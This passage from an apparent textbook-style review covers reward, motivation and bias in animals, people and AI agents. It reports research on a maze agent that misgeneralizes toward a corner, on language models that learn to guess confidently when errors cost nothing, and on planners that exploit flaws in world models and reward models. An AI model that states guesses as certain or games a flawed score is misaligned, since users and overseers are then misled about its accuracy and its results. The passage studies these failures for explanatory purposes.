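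Zhang and colleagues' factor, κ, has to apply to the salt lever without applying equally to every other cue. The rat therefore needs some record that this lever goes with salt, because a learned value of −1 alone could just as well stand for something bitter. The factor is also easy to fit after the fact, because the formula doesn't determine how far κ rises when sodium runs low.

Defining reward by need is one way to tie the change to the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite with a reinforcement learning agent that tracks how far its body is from a target state. In a simple version, reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. If the target is 10 units of sodium and a mouthful adds 3, the mouthful gives a reward of −3 to an agent that already has 10 units and +3 to an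 agent with 5, so the sign reverses without any extra factor. An agent that has only seen the cue would still have to predict how the salt will change its distance from the target.

Studies of human attention have not found such a clear effect. Le and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned that certain images signalled a chocolate smell or a drink, then ate or drank until they wanted no more. One team found some evidence that the images attracted less attention afterwards, but another found no change. The reward in these experiments lost value, whereas salt gained value, and a new need may have more influence than a satisfied one.

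### Wanting without liking

The temporal-difference account gives each cue one value, but Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that reward involves at least two separable processes. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as *liking*, the pleasure of a reward, and *wanting*. *Wanting* here means incentive salience, which draws attention to a thing and makes the animal approach it.

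To measure liking separately from wanting, researchers run a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth, so that the rat doesn't have to seek it, and film the rat's face. Sweet solutions make the rat lick its lips and move its tongue rhythmically, and bitter ones make it gape and shake its head. They measure wanting by whether the animal approaches, works for or eats the reward.

For *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine, to destroy almost all of the dopamine supply to rats' striatum, a region deep in the brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted to sugar and bitter solutions as before. Wyvell and Berridge (2000) injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into part of the same region. When a cue for sugar appeared, the rats pressed a lever for sugar much more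 than usual, although no sugar came. The injections did not make their faces react more positively to the taste.

Changing dopamine could make the rats pursue sugar more or less hard, while the facial measure of liking stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that wanting can change without liking, because the researchers altered the brain directly and measured both. The experiments don't settle whether the facial reactions reflect pleasure that the rat feels. The capture experiments can't separate wanting from liking, because a 16-millisecond delay doesn't show whether anyone had come to enjoy the colour red.

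### The cheese and the corner

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an artificial agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) described a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Heading for the cheese and heading for the top right therefore earned nearly the same reward. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the top-right corner.

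Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside this network. They began with about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a fork between the cheese and the corner. Someone who always guessed that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent had thus learned to seek cheese fairly well, and the corner drew it away in at most 29% of these mazes. (In some mazes it reached neither.)

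A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, correctly predicted which way the agent went 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. So cheese just behind a wall may attract the agent more than cheese the same number of steps away along an open corridor.

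About halfway through the network, the image of the maze becomes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 × 16. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, they copied the 11 grids from one maze into the network's processing of another. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, and to a smaller extent through something else.

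The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, to 5.5. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

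The agent seems able to represent the cheese and still not pursue it. When Mini and colleagues copied in channels from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the agent ignored the location those channels encoded. When the cheese in the copied maze was near the top right, the agent went to that location. Unlike the orchard robot, whose network encodes scabbed and clean apples alike, this agent has usable information about the cheese, but its tendency to go to the corner is stronger. The evidence for this point consists mainly of example mazes, though, and the researchers did not report how often the channels correctly located cheese that the agent then passed by.

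Later work has tried to prevent the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in grid worlds where the intended goal and a substitute, such as a corner, nearly always coincided. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes pursued the substitute. Training that favoured the mazes where an agent fell furthest short of the best possible score was more robust, because it more often included the rare mazes where the goal and the substitute differed. It did not succeed in every case.

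### What could still change

An old cue can keep influencing an agent because the agent fails to learn from new evidence, or because it can no longer learn at all. The experiments differ in which of these explanations applies.

| Case | What changed | What could still adapt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours that had paid | Payments stopped | The person's learned values | The delay could last for days, but faded over unrewarded trials in some experiments |
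| Colours that signalled fruit | The fruits' values | The person's learned values | After a swap, attention shifted only with new experience |
| Lever that signalled salt | The rat's sodium level | The effect of bodily state on old learning | The rat approached at once |
| Maze network | The cheese's location | Nothing | The agent often went to the corner |

The maze network's weights were fixed, so its repeated trips to the corner don't show that the habit would resist correction. The human results are better evidence of resistance, because the participants could have learned but sometimes learned slowly or not at all.

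The cases also differ in what had earned the reward. The high-paying colour predicted money, and its pull became outdated when the payments stopped. In the maze, cheese was always the intended goal, and the corner had only been a good place to look for it. The unrewarded Pong ball fits neither description.

A network with fixed weights can still adjust if it has some form of memory. In *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, Zhang and Cao (2026) trained an agent to reach goals while avoiding moving obstacles, then added a running record of recent goal locations. For 90 trials, 70% of the goals appeared on the left. While waiting for each new goal, the agent drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left, whereas the same agent without the memory stayed near the centre. Over the next 90 trials, when goals appeared equally often on both sides, the drift disappeared, although no weight had changed.

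With the researchers' update rate of 0.15, and assuming one update per goal, a goal's influence on the memory fades quickly, halving after a little over four more goals. However, the experiment doesn't involve reward. The agent learned to move by copying demonstrations, and its memory recorded where goals had been, not their value. The experiment therefore shows how a fixed network can lose an old preference, but not how it would lose one learned from reward.

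The salt experiment is harder to reproduce in a machine. A robot that receives its battery level as an input could drive to a charger as soon as the level drops, with no change to its weights. (Payoffs in a language model's prompt are also inputs.) But the robot would normally have practised with both full and low batteries, while the rats had never been short of sodium before.

A fairer test would keep the battery full throughout training and let it run down only afterwards. An ordinary network would probably fail, because the battery input would never vary in training and the network would not learn how to respond to a change. The homeostatic agent has an advantage because its designers built in the relation between need and reward. To match the rats, it would also have to learn which cue leads to a thing while that thing is still worth avoiding, before the need for it arises.

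## How payoffs change what an observer reports seeing

Observers need many paid trials before a colour captures their attention. Payoffs can change their answers much faster, by shifting the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Signal detection theory* provides measures of both and a way to calculate which criterion earns the most.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint signal is present. On each trial, the observer's senses produce a number, x, which tends to be higher when the signal is there but varies because of noise. In the standard model, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out, the values of x form two bell curves of equal width, one for trials with the signal and one for trials without it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The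 observer says "signal" whenever x is above a threshold called the criterion.

Suppose the noise curve is centred at 0 and the signal curve at 1, so that d′ = 1. If half the trials contain a signal and every correct answer earns the same reward, the best criterion is halfway between the two centres, at 0.5. The observer then reports 69% of the signals (hits) and reports a signal on 31% of the trials without one (false alarms).

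When payoffs are unequal, the observer earns the most by saying "signal" whenever

p(x | signal) / p(x | noise) > β

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] · (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss)

The ratio in the top line measures how much better x fits a signal than noise. In the formula for β, P is how common each kind of trial is and V is the value of each outcome. CR stands for a correct rejection, which means rightly saying that nothing is there, and FA for a false alarm. For two bell curves of equal width, this rule puts the criterion at

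x* = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

If a hit earns 4 points, a correct rejection earns 1, and either kind of error earns nothing, then β is 1/4 and the best criterion falls to 0.5 − 1.39 = −0.89.

| | Criterion at 0.5 | Criterion at −0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69% | 97% |
| False alarms | 31% | 81% |
| Correct answers overall | 69% | 58% |
| Points per trial | 1.73 | 2.03 |

The observer is wrong more often and earns more. The evidence now adds almost nothing to its earnings, because an observer who ignored it and always said "signal" would earn 2 points per trial.

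The observer is no better than before at telling signal from noise. Sensitivity is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z turns a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. It is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 with the old criterion and 1.89 − 0.89 = 1 with the new one. Only the confidence the observer requires to report a signal has changed, from 50% to 20%, because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8.

People can learn such a bias from rewards alone. Chen, Jimura and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple brain networks contribute to the acquisition of bias in perceptual decision-making*, asked people whether a cloud of dots was moving up or down. A coloured cross before each trial signalled which correct answer would earn more points, but nobody explained this to the participants. Over 280 trials, they gradually came to favour the better-paid answer. A reinforcement learning model fitted their choices well. In simplified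 form, it is

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b · (Q_up − Q_down) + k · S]))

S is the strength of the upward motion, b and k are weights, and each Q is the learned value of an answer. Prediction errors update the Q values after every trial. Because the model adds these learned values to the evidence, payoffs matter most when the dots barely show a direction.

Signal detection theory can't show whether a payoff has changed the criterion or the evidence. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that shifting the evidence one way has the same effect as shifting the criterion the other way. If the criterion stayed at 0.5 and every x rose by 1.39, hits and false alarms would again be 97% and 81%. So if everything looked more like a signal to one observer, and another observer required less evidence, the two would give the same answers.

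### A head start or a steady push

Response times provide more information, and the *drift diffusion model* uses them. It assumes that an observer adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, each of which triggers an answer. In each short interval dt, the total changes by

dx = v · dt + noise

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and its sign shows which answer the evidence favours. A payoff could bias the decision by moving the starting point closer to the better-paid answer, which gives that answer a head start. It could also bias the drift rate, so that the accumulated evidence keeps moving toward that answer.

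A biased start and a biased drift can produce the same proportion of better-paid answers, but gathering more evidence reduces the effect of a biased start and increases that of a biased drift. Suppose an image favours neither answer, the thresholds are 2 units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit after one second. A head start of 0.2 units towards the better-paid answer leads to that answer 60% of the time, and so does a drift of 0.2 units per second. If the observer becomes more careful and moves the thresholds to 4 units apart, the head start produces the better-paid answer only 55% of the time, while the drift produces it 69% of the time.

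Researchers often interpret a biased start as a bias in responding and a biased drift as a bias in perceiving. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, give two reasons to doubt the second interpretation. A response bias that grows during a trial can also look like biased drift, and rewards change the drift rate in tasks where people only have to make a movement.

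In an earlier experiment, *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* (Wolf and Lappe, 2022), 36 students had to look at whichever of four discs changed second and ignore the one that changed first. They were faster and more accurate on trials that paid up to 10 cents than on unpaid ones. In the fitted model, a higher drift rate partly explained this improvement. The reward made them better at picking the correct disc rather than biasing them toward a favoured answer.

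### Favouring good news when only accuracy pays

In the examples so far, leaning toward the better-paid answer is a good strategy. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, found a similar bias where it could only lose people money. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether the factory made mostly televisions or mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they earned points for correct judgements and lost points for wrong ones.

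Each participant had also "invested" in one type of factory. They gained points whenever they were in that type and lost points whenever they were in the other, regardless of their answers. The researchers checked that participants understood this. Participants therefore had a reason to hope for one factory but no reason to say they were in it.

Participants were still biased towards judging that they were in the good factory. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones, but only 25% of the good factories for bad ones. They also judged a factory good after watching fewer items, and with a smaller share of the items supporting that judgement, than when they judged it bad. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern.

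The best-fitting drift diffusion model was biased in both starting point and drift. The average starting point was 51.2% of the way toward the "good factory" threshold, slightly above the neutral 50%, and only 62% of participants' individual estimates showed this bias. The bias in drift appeared in 87% of them. Gesiarz and colleagues conclude that people gave more weight to desirable evidence. But the best model changed the drift by a fixed amount, and it fitted better than models in which the change depended on the strength of the evidence. The drift bias could equally be a constant pull toward the "good factory" answer, regardless of the evidence.

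The participants presumably had no trouble telling a television from a telephone. Their bias was in what they concluded about the factory, which they could not see, so the experiment is evidence of wishful thinking more than of biased perception.

### Do people see what they want to see?

To test for wishful seeing, experimenters need a stimulus that people can see in more than one way. Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, told students that a computer would assign them either fresh orange juice or a foul-smelling vegetable drink. A letter meant juice for some students, and a number meant juice for others. The screen showed a figure for 0.4 seconds that could be read as either B or 13, and then the computer appeared to crash. The experimenter asked, as if in passing, whether anything had appeared before the crash.

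Of the students hoping for a letter, 72% reported a B and none reported a 13. Of those hoping for a number, 61% reported a 13 and 24% a B. The rest said they had seen nothing. When another 28 students saw an unambiguous B or 13, all of them reported it correctly, even when that meant getting the vegetable drink. So the students weren't willing to say just anything to get the juice, although lying about a clear image is harder than choosing the convenient reading of an unclear one.

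To test for dishonest reporting, Balcetis and Dunning changed the payoffs after people had looked. They showed 27 students a drawing that could be a horse or a seal, then said that there had been a mistake and that the other kind of animal would earn the juice. If students had noticed both animals and reported the profitable one, their answers should have followed the new rule. Instead, all 13 who had originally hoped for a farm animal reported a horse. Of the 14 who had hoped for a sea creature, four reported a seal, eight a horse, and two nothing. This is good evidence against dishonest reporting, but the support for wishful seeing depends on the four students who reported a seal.

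In another experiment, a hidden camera filmed where students looked when they had to classify the same drawing. Their first glance tended to go to the label for the animal they wanted. They were about to click on one of the labels, so this measure is not fully independent of their response. A separate experiment measured how quickly people recognised words such as "saddle" or "flipper". After seeing the drawing, they were faster to recognise words related to the animal they wanted, but this advantage didn't correlate with which animal they reported.

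Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argue that none of the hundreds of experiments on the question shows that desires or beliefs directly change what people see. They offer other explanations for the results, often backed by follow-up experiments. For example, people wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but the effect disappeared when experimenters said that the backpack held monitoring equipment. Apparently the participants had guessed what the backpack was for and adjusted their answers. Firestone and Scholl also suggest that readers try putting a $20 bill next to a $1 bill at home to check whether the $20 bill looks closer.

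Firestone and Scholl object to the B/13 experiment because nobody measured attention. People can often switch between the two readings of an ambiguous figure by attending to a different part of it. Firestone and Scholl compare shifting attention to moving the eyes or turning off the light, which changes the input to vision but not how vision processes it. Changing the payoffs after people have looked doesn't answer this objection, because hope could already have directed their attention to one part of the drawing.

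Part of the dispute is about what counts as wishful seeing. The philosopher Susanna Siegel, in *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?*, imagines Jill, who wants Jack to be happy. That wish might make his neutral face look happy to her, or it might lead her to notice his bouncy step and miss his furrowed brow and slumped shoulders. Siegel counts both as wishful seeing, because in both cases Jill's desire helps make her see Jack as happy. Firestone and Scholl could accept the second case, in which Jill selects what she sees, and still hold that desire doesn't affect visual processing.

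In a brain-scanning experiment that the psychologist Yuan Chang Leong and three colleagues published in 2019, 30 people saw blends of a face and a scene and earned 10 cents for correctly saying which was stronger. On some trials, a word shown before the image told participants which of the two a supposed teammate had bet on. Whatever they answered, they won 40 cents if the teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. On other trials an opponent made the bet, so participants hoped for the opposite of the word shown. This ruled out the explanation that people had merely repeated the word they had just read.

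People leaned toward the image they hoped for, and those who leaned more earned less. As in the factory game, the best model had a biased start and a biased drift. Activity in visual areas of the brain also looked more like a response to the hoped-for image, and this effect was stronger in people with more biased drift. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* takes the broader evidence to show that motivation biases both perception and action, through separate brain systems. But activity in visual areas can't settle the dispute with Firestone and Scholl by itself, because a change in attention or gaze could also affect it.

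### Where people look

Wolf and colleagues ran four experiments to separate perceiving, responding and looking. In one, 60 people looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two places on a screen. Digits were mostly high at one place and mostly low at the other, and correctly reporting a digit earned its value in points. Correctly reporting that no digit was present earned 5 points, and any error lost 5.

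Sensitivity was slightly higher at the high-value place (d′ of 0.63 compared with 0.45), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People's eyes also landed a little closer to the high-value place. Those whose eyes landed nearer to it detected digits better there and worse at the other place, and the difference in sensitivity disappeared once the researchers accounted for gaze. A measure of attention taken before any targets appeared didn't differ between the places, though attention may have shifted later.

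Participants were also readier to report a digit at the high-value place. The formula for β shows that when people are unsure, aiming for accuracy doesn't quite earn them the most, although Wolf and colleagues say that accurate answers do. For a typical high digit of 7, β is 10/12, so the best criterion is about 0.3 below neutral, close to the participants' average of 0.24 below. For a typical low digit of 3, the best criterion is about 0.5 above neutral, but their average was 0.09 below, so they reported digits there too readily.

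The next experiment used eye movements to measure perception without asking about it. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. When people follow a moving object, their eyes tend to match the speed they perceive. In a block without special payoffs, eye speed and reports agreed closely. The researchers then paid 10 cents for a correct answer when one dot, such as the first, was faster, and 1 cent when the other was faster.

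The reports shifted strongly toward the better-paid dot, but the eye movements did not. On a common scale, the average bias was 1.75 in the reports and 0.04 in the eye movements. The bias in the reports was good strategy, since naming the better-paid dot earns more on average whenever that dot has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being faster. The eye movements are better evidence about perception, but they don't rule out a smaller effect of the payoff on it. With only 20 people, the 95% interval for the eye-movement bias runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so a perceptual bias half as large as the one in the reports remains possible.

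This fits the earlier finding by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues that payoffs changed whether people called a line long, but not the length they drew.

The other two experiments tested whether gaze could explain how people see ambiguous figures. Sixteen people viewed the B/13 figure, the horse-seal drawing (which Wolf and colleagues call seal-donkey), other illusions, and blends of faces and houses. Their gaze usually shifted about 0.3 seconds before they reported a change in what they saw. They also looked at different places depending on which version the researchers asked them to see, although the researchers gave no instructions about eye movements.

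Finally, 24 people had to keep their eyes on one of two places in each image. Overall, this made them more likely to see the version that went with that place. The effect was clear for B/13 but not for the horse-seal drawing (p = 0.107), the figure Balcetis and Dunning used in most of their experiments. With face-house blends, the face and house seemed equally strong at 43% face when people looked between the eyes, and at 49% when they looked at part of the house.

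Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation changes where people look and what they say, but not how the brain interprets what the eyes take in. Their evidence comes from separate experiments. Payoffs changed where people looked when they searched for digits, and where people looked changed what they saw in ambiguous images, but neither experiment with ambiguous images varied the payoffs. Gaze also had little opportunity to affect what people saw in the original B/13 experiment, where the figure was only an inch high and disappeared after 0.4 seconds. But attention can shift without eye movements, so Firestone and Scholl's objection still applies to that experiment. A direct test would pay people for one version of an ambiguous image while keeping their gaze fixed.

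Their conclusion also concerns fairly brief payoffs. In Schaffner and colleagues' experiments, hundreds of trials of reward training changed how precisely people encoded angles. Payoffs may therefore affect perception more through long practice than through what people hope to see in the next image.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

A language model faces a similar decision when it has to answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. Many scoring rules give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention. If errors cost k points, a guess that has probability c of being right earns, on average,

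c − k · (1 − c)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If errors carry no penalty, a guess made with 20% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should guess. If an error loses one point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. In general, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining when the model's confidence c is above k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for an error. With no penalty, this threshold is zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

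Under REINFORCE, if errors carry no penalty, wrong guesses don't discourage guessing, while every lucky guess makes it more likely, much as with the geometry problems. If each error loses a point, four out of five guesses at 20% confidence make guessing less likely. A model can learn to guess without misjudging anything. It may accurately represent its confidence as 20% and still state the answer as if it were sure.

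Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks that developers compete on score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 75%, each error loses the model three points. They also argue that, for statistical reasons, models learn to produce some false statements during pretraining, before anyone rewards them for guessing.

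Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this by taking the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

These rates alone don't show what caused them, because the models differ in much more than how their developers scored errors, including their training data and knowledge. Signal detection theory also requires a hit rate. If a hit means answering a question that the model would get right, the guess rate corresponds only to the false alarm rate. Suppose two models both guess on 50% of the questions they can't answer, but differ in their sensitivity, or how well they distinguish those questions from ones they can answer. A model with a sensitivity of 1 would withhold 16% of its correct answers, while a model with a sensitivity of 2 would withhold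 only 2%. A stricter criterion alone would make the less sensitive model withhold even more correct answers, so it would need better knowledge of its own limits.

Researchers could test how much the scoring matters by training copies of one model with different penalties for errors and giving them all the same questions. They would need to count both the correct answers each copy withholds and its wrong guesses. If a higher penalty reduced guessing but left sensitivity the same, it would have changed only how much confidence the model requires before it answers.

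## How planning can tilt beliefs toward good outcomes

An agent that plans ahead can be too optimistic about where its actions will lead, as when the orchard robot keeps driving round to bare branches. People in the factory experiment favored the conclusion that paid them, but a planning algorithm can show the same bias because of how it calculates. The error may be in the agent's belief about what will happen, its estimate of what that is worth, or the input from its sensors.

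### Assuming success

*Control as inference* treats planning as a question about probability: given that the agent succeeds, what did it probably do? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary variable O to each time step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal". Its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures that. The algorithm then assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers which actions are likely given that assumption. Actions that tend to lead to high reward come out as likely, so the agent takes them.

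However, success is evidence of good luck as well as good actions. Let exp(V(s′)) be the probability that every remaining step is optimal, starting from situation s′. By Bayes' rule, the probability of reaching s′, given success, is

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible next situations. Assuming success therefore multiplies the probability of each next situation by exp(V) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

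Suppose a distant tree has a 10% chance of bearing a huge crop, and V is 3 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. (Only the difference matters, so 0 and −3 would give the same result.) Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the weights are 0.1 × 20.1 = 2.01 for a huge crop and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 otherwise. The probability of a huge crop becomes 2.01/2.91, or about 69%.

The algorithm correctly calculates that 69% of successful trips would find the huge crop. This figure is a false belief only if the robot uses it to forecast the next trip. The tilt also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both values of V raises the 69% to 98%, although the tree is no more likely to have fruit.

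The tilt can lead to bad choices. In Levine's formula, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

If the drive itself earns no reward, the formula values the distant tree at log 2.91, or 1.07, although the average of V is only 0.3. A robot using this formula would choose the distant tree over a nearby one whose V is known to be 0.5.

Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. The algorithm may change the probabilities of the agent's actions, but it has to use the original probabilities for what follows them. The value then becomes

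Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

With the correction, the probability of the huge crop returns to 10%, the distant tree is worth 0.3, and the robot chooses the nearby one. If every action has only one possible result, the correction changes nothing because there are no probabilities to tilt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. But approximate inference doesn't always remove it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that one common approximation, which leaves the dynamics free to change, also tilts them toward high-value situations.

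### A model that is optimistic by design

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, kept the tilt and corrected the reward instead. An agent with a *world model*, a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to, usually trains the model to be accurate and the policy to earn reward inside it. The researchers trained both on one objective. For a task with a single step, it amounts to the average, over outcomes generated by the model, of

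log R + log(p/q)

R is the reward for an outcome, p is its probability in the real environment, and q is its probability in the model. The second term penalises outcomes that the model makes too likely. The best model under this objective makes q proportional to p · R, so it favours good outcomes.

Suppose an action earns 20 points with 10% probability and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 2.9 points. The best model raises the probability of the 20 points to 2/2.9, again 69%. An agent that counted plain reward in this model would expect 14.1 points. With the penalty, both outcomes score log 2.9, the logarithm of the true average. The agent therefore estimates the action's value correctly even though it overestimates the chance of earning 20 points. For longer tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return under any model.

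In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the trained model predicted that the noise would push it toward the goal. The agent learned the task faster than one that applied Q-learning, a standard value-based method, to a perfect model. The researchers tested the policies in the real grid rather than in the model, and they attribute the improvement to the model's optimism. Optimism may help by leading the agent to a distant reward sooner, but the two agents also maximised different rewards.

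Optimism doesn't make a risky action any better, and it can do harm without the right correction. An earlier method, VMBPO, also trains an optimistic model but leaves out the logarithm of the reward. In a small test, its agent chose a state with slightly higher reward where "wind" blew it away half the time, and it earned less than it would have in the calmer state. In another test, the model was too coarse to represent walls accurately. With the full method, the agent found a way around the walls, but without the penalty it tried to go through them.

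The penalty also discourages an agent from exploring places that its model predicts badly. For larger simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the penalty from the policy's reward, so the guarantee no longer applied. This version roughly matched a leading method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, though the researchers suspect it did better on the manipulation tasks because its model was more accurate. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's arm before the arm touched it. The researchers suggest that such errors make exploration easier, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

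### The highest of several noisy estimates

Value estimates can also become too high by accident. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three of the four equally likely combinations and −1 in the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, even though each action's estimate averages 0. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 1.

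This *maximisation bias* affects Q-learning, the method behind DQN, because it moves each value estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available next. An overestimate in one situation therefore spreads to the situations that lead to it. Here the falsehood lies in the value estimate, and the robot could know exactly what hangs on every tree and still make this error. If it overestimated every action equally, its choices would stay the same. The bias does harm when it changes which action looks best.

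*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example, if their errors are independent, the second estimate of the chosen action is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average returns to 0. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the value of the best one, because noise sometimes leads it to choose a worse action.

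Independent estimates are hard to get from neural networks. Double DQN, a popular version, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator, so the two make similar errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated action values in every Atari game they tested except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, with some shared layers. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games and played better in 47.

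Fully separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved on Double DQN's aggregate score by only 23%, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with artificial noise, taking the maximum led to faster learning than averaging over the policy's actions, although the estimates settled above the true values.

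### When planners find a model's mistakes

A planner that searches a world model picks the highest-scoring plan, often from a very large number of imagined ones. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a longer search gives the planner more chances to find overrated plans.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this in a simulated maze. Their planner repeatedly adjusted its actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. At 720 points, the researchers executed the plans and compared the results with the predictions. The actual distance from the goal, measured in the model's internal representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten adjustments but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

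The same model was much more accurate about plans that the planner had not optimised. In a test at 300 points, the average gap was 17.4 for optimised plans but only 1.9 for action sequences from the training data. It was 1.2 for plans from a separate network that had learned to propose actions for reaching a given goal. Those plans also aimed at the goal, so having a goal doesn't explain the error. The model was wrong about the particular plans that the search had selected. Liu and colleagues therefore let the network propose plans and used the model mainly to choose among them. The best of 100 proposals, with no adjustment, ended 20.2 from the goal on average, closer than the optimised plans.

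In theory, nearly every imperfect model has errors that a planner could exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where the model ranks one policy above another and reality ranks them the other way round. It proves that such a pair exists for almost any inaccurate model if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. Many of these reversals are tiny, so the more useful result is a limit on their size. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the model and reality can't both favour opposite policies by more than ε points as long as

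planning horizon < √(ε/δ)

where δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities. With an error of 1% and a tolerance of 1 point, the planner can safely look 10 steps ahead. To look 100 steps ahead, it would need a model with an error of 0.01%.

The problem doesn't always appear in practice. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a robot policy that trained for 200 steps inside a video-generating model. Its success rate in a separate physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and the video model's estimate stayed within 1.6 points of that rate. Such a short run doesn't rule out exploitation after longer optimisation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found little difference between predicted and actual returns on one task, probably because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

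A world model can also be too optimistic before a planner searches it. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested robot world models on fixed sequences of actions and found that existing models sometimes showed the task as completed after a failed grasp. Its own model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

One common correction is to reduce the reward for imagined events that look unreliable. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score how unrealistic each stretch of imagined video was, and reduced the reward more for less realistic stretches. Robot policies trained this way succeeded on 63.7% of simulated tasks, compared with 60.9% for the next best method and 48.7% before training. The researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each group of tasks and reported the results for those choices. This may overstate the gain,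 because picking the highest of several noisy results is itself a source of maximisation bias.

### True predictions and wrong scores

Search can go wrong even when an agent predicts outcomes perfectly, if it misjudges how good they are. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested this with a planner that used the true simulator but scored its plans with a reward model trained on preference labels, so the errors were in its reward estimates. Searching harder reduced the true return by up to 76%. In one task, with 300 human labels, harder search left a drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the policy that the planner started from had opened it in all 10 of its own runs.

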